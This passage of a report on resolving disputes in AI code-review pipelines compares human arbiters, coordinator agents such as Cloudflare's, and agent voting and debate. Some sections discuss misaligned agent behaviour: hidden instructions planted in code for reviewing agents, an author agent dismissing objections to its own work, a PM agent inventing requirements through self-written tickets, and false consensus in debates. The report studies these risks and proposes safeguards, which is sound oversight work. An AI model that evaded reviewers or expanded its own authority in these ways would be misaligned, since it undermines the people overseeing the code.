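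It is less certain whether the code became safer. The risk score is a model's prediction, and Paraspatki and colleagues did not measure whether the process prevented incidents. Authors who knew that a score was holding up their change may have revised the code in ways that lowered the score more than the risk. The increase in abandoned diffs is also ambiguous, since authors may have dropped bad changes or good ones. The researchers introduced the reviewer and the warning together, so the results cannot show how much each contributed.

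The added time may not be as small in an agentic pipeline. Meta's engineers were already reviewing each other's changes, so the experiment measured how much time more attention added to an existing human process. A pipeline that normally runs without people has to interrupt someone and wait for them to learn the context.

A second experiment tested a new way of choosing which reviewers to recommend. Engineers had complained that the recommended reviewers often lacked the relevant context, because the original recommender mainly predicted who would respond. Meta trained a new one to favour people who had recently worked with the diff's author and on the files being changed. In a two-week trial on 5,372 high-risk diffs, the new recommender's reviewers commented 9.94% more and accepted 7.77% more diffs than the old one's. The share of diffs that ended below the risk threshold did not change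 significantly.

More than half of the weight in the new recommender's training target came from the reviewer's past attention to the author and collaboration with them. These signals are hard to apply when the author is an agent, so a pipeline would have to rely more on the reviewer's experience with the files and the product. Meta's procedure for correcting a poor match is easier to copy. Anyone involved can reassign the review and select a reason, such as "does not have context", and Meta uses these reasons to improve later recommendations.

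### When a person only confirms a recommendation

Some pipelines have an agent propose a ruling and a person confirm it. This saves time but encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output with too little scrutiny. The person may approve a wrong ruling, or overlook a problem because no agent mentioned it. Approval fatigue, a decline in attention as requests pile up, makes both mistakes more likely.

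Research on code review offers indirect evidence of these effects. Kamalı and colleagues cite work in which reviewers with AI assistance reported more low-severity issues but no more high-severity defects, which they take as a sign that automated support can draw attention toward easier problems. If so, an arbiter who starts from an agent's summary may carefully check the points it lists and still miss the most important problem.

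The evidence on fatigue is weaker. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams. In its data on 22,000 developers, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high AI adoption. Osmani concludes that reviewers could not keep up with the volume. That is plausible, but the data are observational, and they measure how many reviews were skipped, not how carefully the rest were done.

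Kamalı and colleagues cite a guideline that people should review no more than 200 lines of code an hour. A thousand-line change would take at least five hours at that rate, so someone who approves it in ten minutes is relying on the tests, the agents or luck. A decision brief reduces the task to one question and a few relevant lines, but it cannot help an arbiter who receives fifty briefs a day.

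Neither finding shows how often people confirm wrong rulings, and the value of a confirmation step depends on that rate. Suppose an agent recommends rulings on 100 disputes and gets 10 wrong. A person who confirms everything leaves all 10 errors in place and spends time doing it. A more careful person might catch five of the wrong rulings but also overturn one in twenty of the 90 correct ones, creating 4.5 new errors on average, so the total falls only from 10 to 9.5. A confirmation step is worth having only if the person catches a good share of the wrong rulings and leaves nearly all the correct ones alone.

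A team can estimate both rates by comparing provisional answers, recommendations and final rulings with later test results or incidents. It can also withhold the recommendation entirely in a random sample of disputes. If arbiters side with the agent much more often when they can see its recommendation, the recommendation is influencing them. That is only a problem if they also follow it when it is wrong, so those are the cases to examine.

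Writing a provisional answer first should reduce automation bias because the arbiter has to look at the evidence before seeing the agent's conclusion. But people can become attached to a hasty first answer. The extra step is most worthwhile when the decision is hard to reverse or depends on the arbiter's judgement. For a small, reversible choice, the extra effort may outweigh the harm from an occasional mistake.

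### Whether to keep people in the role

Monperrus argues that mandatory human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and that time stays roughly constant. The benefit shrinks as agents improve, because they leave fewer defects for a person to catch. Eventually the benefit no longer justifies the time, and Monperrus believes this is already true of routine changes.

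The reasoning is sound if agents catch most of what people would catch, but the paper has no direct measurement of that. Monperrus lists comparing agents with human reviewers on changes with known defects as an open research question, and concedes that claims about which is better rest on proxy evidence until someone does this. Much of the paper's evidence is about agents' ability to fix reported problems, and an agent that can fix a known bug may still miss bugs that nobody has reported.

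The case against human reviewers' accuracy is stronger. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the code they approved, and one at Microsoft in which only 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect. Both they and Monperrus accept that people miss a lot, but Monperrus would hand the inspection to agents, while Kamalı and colleagues would give human reviewers better evidence, including test runs and an analysis of which other parts of the program a change affects.

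Under Monperrus's alternative, people would read a structured summary of what the agents had agreed and step in only when the agents reported uncertainty or the change crossed a risk threshold. This puts the person in the confirming role where automation bias is most likely. It also depends on agents detecting their own uncertainty, and the ten that agreed on the false OpenSSL flaw reported none. Monperrus recognises that models from the same family may share blind spots and that an attacker could hide instructions to a reviewing agent in the code. The paper proposes remedies including several independent models and specialised security reviewers, but acknowledges that no complete defence against hidden instructions exists.

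The two sides disagree about approval, but they are much closer on disputes about requirements. Monperrus would keep human oversight for changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The password page and the unprotected deletion endpoint both fit that description. A team could accept Monperrus's case for letting agents approve routine changes and still send these disputes to a person.

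Review also helps a team understand its own software. Osmani writes that developers used to learn how a system fitted together by reading each other's changes, though nobody had planned it that way. Monperrus replies that agents can explain any part of the code on demand, but acknowledges that teams could lose the informal conversations in which people share unwritten knowledge. The paper suggests pair programming, design discussions and mentoring as replacements. Osmani accepts that the benefit is smaller for a solo developer, who has no team to keep informed, and that a prototype due to be discarded next week needs less shared understanding than a system that must last for years.

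Requiring human approval does not guarantee that knowledge spreads through the team. If one developer directs the agent, checks its work and merges it, as in most of the pull requests in the Rochester count, the rest of the team learns little. To spread knowledge, a team has to rotate reviewers or discuss important changes together, and it could do either without requiring a person to approve every change.

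A team also needs a shared understanding of its code to arbitrate at all. A person who has not read the code for a year may not know that the gateway already checks logins, or which customers depend on an old route. If a team stops reading routine changes, it can still send difficult disputes to a person, but over time fewer of its members will be able to judge them well. Arbiters could keep some of that knowledge current by reviewing a small sample of ordinary changes, which would take a fraction of the work of reviewing everything.

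## Giving the final call to a coordinator or PM agent

A coordinator agent can rule on every disputed change within minutes, and its rulings don't become less careful as the day goes on. But it has only the information the pipeline gives it, and models that judge code make systematic mistakes. Cloudflare's April 2026 account of its review system describes the design of such an agent and includes a month of figures, most of which concern approval. The coordinator decides whether a change may merge, and it settles conflicts between reviewers only as part of that decision.

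### How Cloudflare's coordinator reaches a verdict

Software first sorts each merge request by size and sensitivity. A change of ten lines or fewer normally goes to one general reviewer and a coordinator, and a change of up to 100 lines goes to a slightly larger group. All the specialists review larger changes and any change to a file whose path suggests security, such as one in an "auth" or "crypto" folder. The coordinator runs on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 for these full reviews, because Cloudflare considers judging the other agents' output the hardest job. A cheaper model coordinates reviews of the smallest changes.

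Each specialist works in its own session, reads whatever source files it needs and returns its findings in a fixed format. The coordinator then makes what Cloudflare calls a judge pass. In a hypothetical case, an engineer submits 300 lines of code that store customer settings in a cache. The code-quality reviewer reports two warnings: the program ignores an error when the cache is unavailable, and a database query looks slow. The performance reviewer also reports the ignored error, and the documentation reviewer suggests a clearer comment.

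The coordinator keeps one copy of the ignored error and moves the slow query to the performance section. It isn't sure about the query, so it opens the source code, finds an index that makes the query fast, and drops the finding. One warning and one suggestion remain, so under the rubric the coordinator approves with comments. If it had kept all three warnings, it could have treated them as a pattern of risk and withdrawn its approval. The verdict depends heavily on what the coordinator filters out before applying the rubric, even though the rubric looks mechanical.

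Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings the coordinator drops, or how many of those were real bugs. A team that copies the design should save every dropped finding with the reason and have someone check a sample. The team also needs a rule for missing reviews. The software stops most specialists after five minutes, and a security reviewer that times out returns no findings, just like one that found no problems. Before the coordinator approves anything, its input should show whether each reviewer finished.

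Another gap in the system as a model for arbitration is that none of its specialists checks whether a change does what the product specification asks. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, engineering standards, and the instruction files that coding agents read. On the password page, the security reviewer might object to the message about missing accounts, but no reviewer would defend it. Cloudflare also doesn't describe a step for choosing between two valid findings with incompatible fixes.

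People do decide the engineering standards in advance. Reimann explains in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that any employee with relevant expertise can propose a standard, and the area's owner gives final approval. The reviewer may then report violations, but these can't block a merge until someone moves the standard to a second stage, enforcement, and even then only violations of requirements worded as "MUST" can. In about four months, the reviewer flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them. Reimann also describes these as 16,000 blocked merges, but when a violation is less severe, the reviewer withholds approval without blocking the merge.

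When the author pushes new commits, the coordinator receives its previous review and the status of each comment. It omits problems the author has fixed and repeats those that remain. A finding that a developer has closed stays closed unless the problem has become materially worse. A reply of "won't fix" or "acknowledged" also closes a finding. If the developer writes "I disagree", the coordinator reads the justification and either closes the thread or argues back.

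A developer can therefore end a dispute at once by giving no reason, but may have to defend any reason they give. These rules let the developer decide many disputes with the reviewers, which makes sense if that person is accountable for the code. It makes much less sense if a coding agent can post the reply, because the agent could dismiss objections to its own work. A pipeline with agent authors should accept "won't fix" only from a person's account.

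### Reading the override rate

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 review runs on 48,095 merge requests, or 2.7 runs per merge request. Cloudflare reports a total of 159,103 findings, but its breakdown by reviewer adds up to only 145,207:

| Reviewer | Critical | Warning | Suggestion | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 6,460 | 29,974 | 38,464 | 8.6% |
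| Documentation | 155 | 9,438 | 16,839 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 65 | 5,032 | 9,518 | 0.4% |
| Security | 484 | 5,685 | 5,816 | 4.0% |
| Engineering standards | 224 | 4,411 | 5,019 | 2.3% |
| Agent instruction files | 18 | 2,675 | 4,185 | 0.3% |
| Releases | 19 | 321 | 405 | 2.6% |
| All | 7,425 | 57,536 | 80,246 | 5.1% |

The company says that security had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in its own breakdown code quality had more than twice that share. The main post also lists three severity levels, while a companion post by Cloudflare (2026), *The AI engineering stack we built internally*, lists four. Neither discrepancy undermines the design, but anyone using these figures as a benchmark should treat them as approximate.

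Cloudflare's engineers used the "break glass" override 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. Engineers have no reason to override an approval, so a coordinator that approved everything would have an override rate of zero. Because the rate doesn't count defects that the coordinator let through, the coordinator may have been wrong more often than the rate suggests.

The rate also misses many wrong objections. A code author who receives one may find it quicker to change a few lines than to argue, or may reply "won't fix". Some overrides have nothing to do with a wrong verdict. The software checks for an override before a review begins, so that an engineer can ship an urgent fix or work around an outage at a model provider.

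It would be better to compare overrides with the number of blocked merge requests, but Cloudflare doesn't publish that number. If each of the 7,425 critical findings came from a different merge request and nothing else caused a block, the 288 overrides would equal 3.9% of blocked merge requests. If the findings came from only 2,000 merge requests, the figure would be 14.4%. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but the second may be at least as realistic as the first, because the coordinator repeats an unfixed finding in every run and the total may count it each time.

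It is also unclear whether a person still had to approve these changes. Cloudflare calls the AI review an initial pass that doesn't replace human review. Yet the coordinator registers its approvals in GitLab, and the company doesn't say whether they count toward the approvals needed to merge. Writing in May 2026 about its work to prevent outages, Cloudflare said that code flagged as departing from its standards requires "additional manual reviews". That doesn't settle whether an ordinary change with a clean AI review could merge without human review. If a person was also reviewing every change, the absence of complaints is partly due to that review.

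A lesson in Anthropic's online academy describes a clearer division of roles. The AI reviewer reports findings but neither approves nor blocks a pull request, and a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code, must still approve it. A team that wants an automatic block can add one using the reviewer's severity counts. Without an automatic block, a wrong finding takes up some of the code owner's time but doesn't stop the change.

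### Combining several reviews into one ruling

Cloudflare's specialists look for different problems, while other designs ask several reviewers the same question and combine their answers. In MARS, a research system in which agents review another agent's answer, three reviewers work independently and each attach a confidence score to their review. A meta-reviewer reads all three reviews and makes one overall decision. The process runs for at most two rounds.

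Because the reviewers work independently, none of them can persuade another to drop a valid objection. The confidence scores are more of a risk. Suppose two reviewers approve a change with a confidence of nine out of ten, and a third rejects it with a confidence of five but supplies an input that crashes the program. A meta-reviewer will approve the change if it relies on the scores and reject it if it runs the input. The scores may help it decide what to check first, but they are a poor basis for its ruling.

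*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes an autonomous development system that merged at least 1,094 pull requests in two financial software products over seven weeks. For questions that need judgement, it convenes a "tribunal" of three AI reviewers, which assess the same work in parallel. The system treats a finding as confirmed if all three report it and as likely if two do. If only one does, the system flags the finding for a person to judge. Under these rules, the false OpenSSL flaw that ten agents agreed on would have counted as confirmed.

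Roy reports that the project's regression tests found no regressions in the merged code. This result reflects the whole system, which also ran extensive tests and simulated user trials, and covers only regressions that the regression tests could detect.

A trial with planted errors gives more direct evidence about a tribunal, though it judged market signals, not code. The system inserted bad signals among the real ones to test its quality checks. For signals that were true but stale or trivial, the catch rate stayed at 33% for more than 70 iterations. A tribunal of GPT, Claude and Gemini caught between zero and two of them each time, with no steady improvement. Fixed rules for recognising stale stories then raised the catch rate to 100%, where it stayed for over 40 iterations. Those rules encode known kinds of failure, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how they would handle new kinds.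 Still, where a program can check a rule, it makes sense to use the program instead of the judge. Cloudflare is doing this with some of its standards, which Reimann says conventional code-checking tools can now test in milliseconds.

The Kitchen Loop also uses moderated discussions for harder questions, such as which architecture to choose or whether to build a feature. Three models from different companies argue over several rounds. A moderator decides who speaks, checks whether the models are converging and writes the conclusion, but must not contribute its own opinions. When Claude moderates, a separate Claude session joins the debate without access to the moderator's notes.

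Roy examined 23 of these discussions, seven of them code reviews. Only two formally converged, and the other 21 ran to the round limit. Yet all 23 concluded "Agreed", which looks like false consensus in the 21 that never converged. Disagreements tended to end when one model conceded, and the first speaker usually defined the problem for the others. No discussion concluded that the team should not build the feature. The discussions did have substance, as the debaters cited specific lines of code and sometimes corrected each other.

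Claude and OpenAI's Codex carried out the analysis and disagreed about part of it. Claude reported that the debaters had ratified every conclusion, while Codex found a discussion with no recorded ratifications. In response to the findings, Roy changed the process so that the models write their opening positions without seeing each other's, the system keeps a list of unresolved issues, and someone must argue against building before a proposal can proceed. These changes address the observed faults, but Roy doesn't compare results from before and after them.

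### How well models judge code

A coordinator can apply a sensible rubric and still be wrong about the code. Jin and Chen found that models wrongly rejected more correct code when they also had to give an explanation and a fix, and a coordinator asked to do the same runs that risk. In their largest set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 267 fewer correct solutions when asked for the verdict alone, but missed up to 19 more bugs.

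That trade-off depends on the model. On another set, Mistral Small became more lenient when it had to explain its answer. Its rate of wrong rejections fell from 35.9% to 31.1%, while the share of buggy solutions it accepted rose from 6.7% to 14.6%. A team should measure both error rates for its own coordinator and prompt. Putting the verdict before the explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the prompts in the experiment already did that. A pipeline could request the verdict and then the reasons in separate calls, but this is an inference from the results and would need its own test.

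Presentation can also sway a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave models pairs of solutions, one good and one bad, and asked which was better. They left the code unchanged and added a note about each solution. One note said that 90% of developers had preferred the first solution's style. Others called that solution a refined version, said it followed an expert handbook, or described its author's tone as confident. The researchers also swapped the order of the solutions, so that each note favoured the good one in half of the trials and the bad one in the other half.

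The notes raised accuracy when they favoured the good solution and often lowered it sharply when they favoured the bad one. In two small open models, appeals to authority, a positive tone, long explanations and the word "refined" all had large effects. A GPT-based judge was also vulnerable. Its accuracy changed most when comparing unit tests, where a note about attractive formatting and trivia lowered it from 77.46% to 62.51%. The two open models had only three to four billion parameters, so they are weak stand-ins for the coordinator Cloudflare uses. The GPT result suggests that larger models are affected too, but doesn't show how strongly the latest ones are.

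A reviewer's finding has many of the same cues. It may cite a standard, sound certain or run to several paragraphs. The simplest remedy is for software to remove model names, vote counts and statements of confidence, and put the evidence in a fixed format, before the coordinator reads the findings. The swing of about 15 percentage points roughly indicates how much this could help in a bad case. The software should keep any citation the coordinator can check, such as a link to a company standard, because it is evidence as well as an appeal to authority.

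To check for order effects, Zhao and colleagues recommend presenting each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If a coordinator chooses the first of two proposed fixes both times, its ruling depends on the order in which they appear. The pipeline can then run a test or send the dispute to a person. Swapping the order exposes an unstable ruling but doesn't correct it, and a stable ruling can still be wrong.

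Judges may also prefer code from their own model family. *Bias in the Loop* tests the effect of a label by including a note that one solution came from the judge's own family. Even without a label, a judge might favour a familiar style. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses a measure that covers both effects, subtracting the share of each source's solutions that pass their tests from the share that the judge accepts. If 60% of one model's solutions pass and the judge accepts 70%, the difference is +0.10, so the judge is too generous to that model.

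A judge can have a coefficient of zero and still be wrong every time. If five of ten solutions are correct and the judge accepts only the five incorrect ones, the two shares are equal and the coefficient is zero. A team should therefore calculate the two error rates as well as the coefficient, and do so for each author model, since a coordinator that is unbiased on average could still accept too much code from its own model family and too little from another. This applies to designs like Cloudflare's, where Anthropic and OpenAI models serve as both coordinators and specialists. Zhao and colleagues cite the 2025 study as finding that large proprietary models such as GPT-4-turbo were the most reliable judges, while smaller ones often accepted incorrect code. That supports using the strongest available model as the coordinator, but the team still needs to test it.

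Sometimes a judge gives no usable verdict. One of the small open models in *Bias in the Loop* answered in the required format only about 44% of the time and often kept writing until it ran out of space. The other used the required format about 99% of the time. Stronger models should fail less often, but when the coordinator does fail to give a usable verdict, the software should retry and then ask a person. It should never treat a missing verdict as approval.

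### What a PM agent can decide

Roy cites MetaGPT and ChatDev as early agent systems that divided work among roles such as PM, architect and tester. There is little direct evidence on how well PM agents arbitrate, so arguments for and against them rest largely on experiments with other judges.

A coordinator or PM agent is naturally suited to deciding whether a change does what the specification says, because it can read and quote the specification. Suppose the specification promises free delivery on orders over £50, and two reviewers disagree about an order of exactly £50. The agent can point to the word "over" and rule that the customer pays for delivery. It can also use the specification to identify a feature that nobody requested.

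Even here, a PM agent needs supervision. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 14.1% of them, the model had added a requirement that was not in the specification, and in 11.7% it had misread one that was. A PM agent that made these mistakes would hold code to the wrong requirements. The pipeline can require the agent to quote the sentence in the specification that supports each ruling, which should expose many of the invented requirements and make misreadings easier to spot.

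The most common error, found in 48.2% of the model's explanations, was a claim that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example that anyone could check. Quotations will not help with this error, so the PM agent should have to support such a claim with an input that produces the wrong result.

The Kitchen Loop has a more thorough way to check whether a feature works. The implementing agent lists the exact commands a user could follow, with the expected output of each. A fresh agent then follows the list without seeing the code or the original request. It runs on a deliberately weak model, because a stronger one might guess its way around unclear instructions. Roy illustrates the need for this with a service that had passed 38 automated tests but failed every job a user submitted, because nobody had connected its main components. A PM agent that read the code and test results could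 easily have approved it. The implementing agent can still leave a requirement off the list if it has misunderstood it, so the PM agent should compare the list with the specification before the test begins.

Disputes are harder to settle when the specification contradicts itself or doesn't cover the issue. A ruling then adds a new requirement, which the PM agent has no authority to do unless someone has delegated it. The agent can gain this power by accident. In the Kitchen Loop, agents and people write tickets in the same backlog, and the implementing agent treats them equally, although it must respect priorities set by people. If a PM agent can write a ticket and later cite it as the specification, it can change what the product should do without the owner's agreement. Every requirement should include a record of who approved it, and an amendment proposed by an agent should not take effect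 until the owner accepts it. Cloudflare's process for engineering standards is a good model because it has a named owner and a separate decision to enforce.

A PM agent's information about users also comes only from records. On the password page, it could search support messages and find customers who never received a reset email because they had mistyped their address. It would find no complaints from customers whose addresses a stranger had collected, because those customers wouldn't know it had happened. More records would add information about the inconvenience but not about the harm. The agent may also have no record of what a salesperson promised last week, or of why the owner rejected the same idea a year ago.

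The agent also can't be held accountable for the result. If the page leaks the customer list, the shop has to deal with its customers and any legal claims, while the agent loses nothing. The agent can describe the risk and estimate its likelihood, but someone accountable to the shop should decide whether the shop accepts a serious risk.

The delivery goal can also bias the agent's rulings. An agent told to release on Friday has a reason to call a security finding minor, postpone it to a later ticket or accept a weak argument that it is false. Any of these can be the right decision, so the bias is hard to see in a single ruling. None of Roy's 23 discussions ended in a "do not build" conclusion, which is consistent with such a bias, although some or all of those projects may have been worth building.

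A team can test whether a deadline biases its PM agent by borrowing the method of *Bias in the Loop*. The team gives the agent a set of past disputes twice, with identical evidence, and mentions a deadline in only one version. If the agent lowers more severity ratings when it sees the deadline, the deadline is changing its assessment of the facts. A separate agent that doesn't know the schedule should then set the severity, because a deadline can justify accepting a known risk but doesn't change how large the risk is.

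## Letting reviewer agents settle it among themselves

Reviewer agents can also settle a dispute without an arbiter, by voting, debating in rounds, or having one agent audit another's review. This avoids the wait for a person and keeps a single coordinator's bias from deciding every case. But the reviewers still need a rule for when the dispute is over, and that rule strongly affects which mistakes get through.

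### How each procedure ends a dispute

Suppose a change to a theatre's website lets customers pay for seats. One of three reviewers reports that two people who pay at the same moment could both receive the last seat, and the other two approve the change. Such a bug would depend on timing, so a quick test might not trigger it.

In a vote, each reviewer answers without seeing the others' responses, and the most common answer wins. The theatre's change passes by two to one, and nobody has to address the objection. Two reviewers who overlooked the same problem can therefore outvote the one who noticed it. Some systems give more weight to the votes of confident agents. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which this worked slightly better than a plain count, but only after the system had calibrated the agents' confidence scores.

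An open debate also starts with separate answers. Each reviewer then reads the others' responses and answers again, until everyone agrees or the debate reaches a limit. If it reaches the limit, a majority vote usually decides. The objecting reviewer might point out that the code checks for a free seat before taking the payment but doesn't reserve it, and persuade the other two. Or it might see two approvals and drop the objection. An agent that gives way without new evidence can lead the debate to a wrong verdict that looks unanimous.

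In a reviewer-critic setup, one agent reviews the code, a critic agent audits the review, and the exchange ends when the two agree. They can reach the wrong agreement if the critic drops a valid objection or the reviewer accepts an invalid one.

Majority voting improves on a single reviewer when each reviewer is usually right, but it can discard real bugs that are hard to see. If three independent reviewers each reach the right verdict 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each notices a subtle bug only 40% of the time, a majority reports it in 35.2% of cases, less often than a single reviewer would. A false alarm that each reviewer raises 20% of the time would win a majority 10.4% of the time. A pipeline can lose fewer real bugs by showing each reported bug to every reviewer and asking whether it is real, since an agent may recognise a problem it didn't find.

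### What debate adds to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much of debate's benefit comes from the discussion and how much from simply having several answers. They gave five copies of a small model questions from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The average accuracy was:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
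| Open debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Open debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting scored higher than debate on average, and longer debates did worse than short ones. However, most of the gap for Qwen comes from the arithmetic questions, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the averages are almost equal. Debate did slightly better on some tasks, including the medical questions (84.2% against 82.4%) when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

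Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an agent's belief as a tally of support for each possible answer, and each peer's answer adds one to the tally. If every agent puts 60% of its belief in the correct answer, its peers will give that answer 60% of the time on average, so reading their answers leaves the expected share at 60%. A single debate may drift toward or away from the correct answer, but on average the discussion doesn't help. The proof depends on treating a peer's message as a bare vote. A message that points to a line of code could help, because the other agents can check that line.

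In an experiment in the same paper, researchers stopped agents from changing an answer once it was correct, and Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. This required knowing the correct answers, so nobody could use it as it stands. But in code review, a successful reproduction can confirm that a single finding is correct. Once a test has triggered the double sale, the pipeline can lock that finding so that no reviewer can overturn it.

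Evidence also improved a debate in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025). Pairs of models looked for errors in other models' responses, which is closer to reviewing than answering quiz questions is. The responses were maths problems written to a set of requirements, checks of factual claims, and judgements about whether a question was answerable.

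When debaters had to defend assigned positions, they invented evidence and made overconfident claims. Four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone, on a measure that combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. When the debaters had to seek consensus, they tended to repeat each other, and a strong model could give up a correct judgement to agree with a weaker model.

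Chen and colleagues then asked the debaters to supply missing evidence, acknowledge each other's correct points and look for flaws in their own claims. Software checked that every quotation matched the source exactly. This version beat voting and repeated answers from one model on the same token budget (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). The result shows that better rules can improve the arguments. But a judge model still read the debate and made the decision, so the result doesn't show that debaters can do without an arbiter.

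### How conformity creates a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a model from the physics of magnets to explain how a slight bias can take over a group. Let *m* be the group's overall leaning, from −1 if every agent rejects a change to +1 if every agent approves it. Leaving out the random variation that affects small groups, the leaning in the next round is:

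*m*(next) = tanh[(*c* × *m* + *b*) / *T*]

Here *c* is the influence of the other agents' answers, which grows with the number of peers each agent can see, and *b* is the agents' own bias. *T* is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1.

Suppose 55% of the agents approve at first, *c* is 1 and *b* is 0.05. At a temperature *T* of 0.5, the share that approves rises to 65%, 80% and then 93% over three rounds, although no agent has learned anything new about the code. At a temperature of 2, the share settles at about 52.5%. The shift between these two patterns happens roughly where *c* / *T* equals 1, and it is more gradual in a small group.

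Okawa tested this on agents acting as judges. Six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, one written by each model, over seven rounds. At low temperatures, a preference for answers from the judges' own model became the consensus within one or two rounds, and agreement with human judgements fell. A team using a review panel may therefore learn little more from a unanimous verdict after two rounds than it did from the first round.

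Raising the temperature weakened the effect, but it also makes reviews less repeatable. Mixing models may be a better remedy. In a controlled test of choices with no correct answer, groups of three identical agents ended with leanings between −0.7 and +0.5, while a group of GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek stayed between −0.5 and +0.2. The agents in these tests saw each other's choices but no reasons for them, so code reviewers who exchange evidence might behave differently. On a test of gender bias, the effect was strongest in DeepSeek, while the GPT models showed little or none.

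Other experiments also found conformity. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model debate difficult questions for three rounds, and they report that the group often did worse than one agent working alone. Choi, Zhu and Li (2026) report in *When Identity Skews Debate* that agents defer to their peers far more often than they stick to their own answers. They propose hiding who gave which answer, so that an agent can't tell its own earlier response from a peer's. This is easy to add to a review pipeline, but an agent can still see which answer is more popular.

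An agent may change its answer because it finds a peer's reasoning sound, because it was asked twice, or because of social pressure. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* separates these causes and still attributes much of the agreement in debates to the last.

### Adding more agents

If reviewers influence each other this easily, a larger team may just spread errors more widely. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using the same tools and computing budget for each. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real open-source software and hidden tests check the result, the average success rates were:

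| Structure | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% |
| Team with a coordinator | 50.6% |
| Peers who debate | 49.4% |
| Agents working separately | 44.4% |

Each model attempted only 20 issues per structure, so the results are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way and the smaller differences mean little. Across all six benchmarks in the study, debating peers succeeded in 47.7% of tasks, single agents in 46.6% and coordinated teams in 46.3%. Although these teams were performing tasks rather than judging work, the figures give no strong reason to prefer peers or a coordinator on accuracy alone.

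The paper reports that errors grew 17.2-fold among agents working separately, 7.8-fold among debating peers and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The 17.2 figure isn't evidence against voting, because that system joined the separate agents' outputs without comparing them or counting votes.

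Kim and colleagues have better evidence that large debates become unwieldy. A curve fitted to their results predicts about 69 turns of reasoning for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten, compared with an average of 7.2 for one agent. On a fixed budget, this leaves each agent in a large team little for studying the problem. Mixing models didn't solve this. In a small trial on web research, mixed groups of debating peers gained about two percentage points, mostly because they included a stronger model. Mixing models may therefore make a panel less prone to conformity without making it much more accurate.

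### Limiting the discussion to a reviewer and a critic

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill try to keep the benefits of disagreement with only two reviewing agents. A main agent writes a version of the code, which the protocol freezes during the review. A reviewer writes a review, and a critic with a fresh context checks it against the code. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer revises the review and the critic checks it again, for up to five rounds.

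Once the reviewer and critic agree on a review, the main agent fixes the problems it lists, and the process starts again on the new version. It stops only when the reviewer finds no flaws on its first attempt and the critic immediately agrees. If they disagree at first, the code goes through another cycle even if they end up approving it.

Freezing the code addresses a problem in Contrast Security's test runs, where the implementing agent edited the code while the reviewers still disagreed about what it should do. With the code frozen, the main agent can't act on a finding that the critic is about to refute, or make a dispute disappear by changing the code partway through. A team that adopts the protocol still has to decide what happens if the reviewer and critic reach the limit without agreeing. Qiu and Gill's instructions for general use allow seven rounds, after which the dispute goes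 to the user.

Their first test used LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style programming problems. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and hidden tests decided whether the final code was correct:

| Method | Agents | All 105 tasks | 57 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One agent that critiques itself | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One separate reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
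| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Reviewer plus critic | 3 | 87% | 43 |

In MARS, a meta-reviewer combines three independent reviews. The paper's text lists 85% and 43 hard tasks for MARS, but also puts it three hard tasks ahead of a single reviewer and five percentage points behind the critic protocol. Those differences match only the figures in the paper's table, so this report uses the table's figures.

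The reviewer and critic solved 91 tasks, MARS solved 86, and one agent solved 81. A gap of five tasks could easily be chance. Even the ten-task gap between the pair and the one agent is slightly smaller than the margin of error for two separate samples of this size. All the methods attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise, but the paper reports only totals.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the critic and how much from extra revisions. With one or two independent reviewers, the main agent revised its code once. MARS allowed two rounds, and the critic protocol returned the code for revision until the code passed cleanly. A fairer test would give a lone reviewer the same number of revisions and tokens.

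With two independent reviewers, the main agent received both reviews and made one revision, so it had to settle any conflict by itself. The reviewers didn't vote, so this result doesn't show that voting fails either.

### When the critic gives in

Writing correct code is only an indirect measure of good reviewing. For a more direct one, Qiu and Gill turned to SWE-PRBench, which contains 100 real pull requests and the comments that people made on them. The agents only had to review each change. A GPT-5.2 judge compared their comments with the human ones and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1:

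| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
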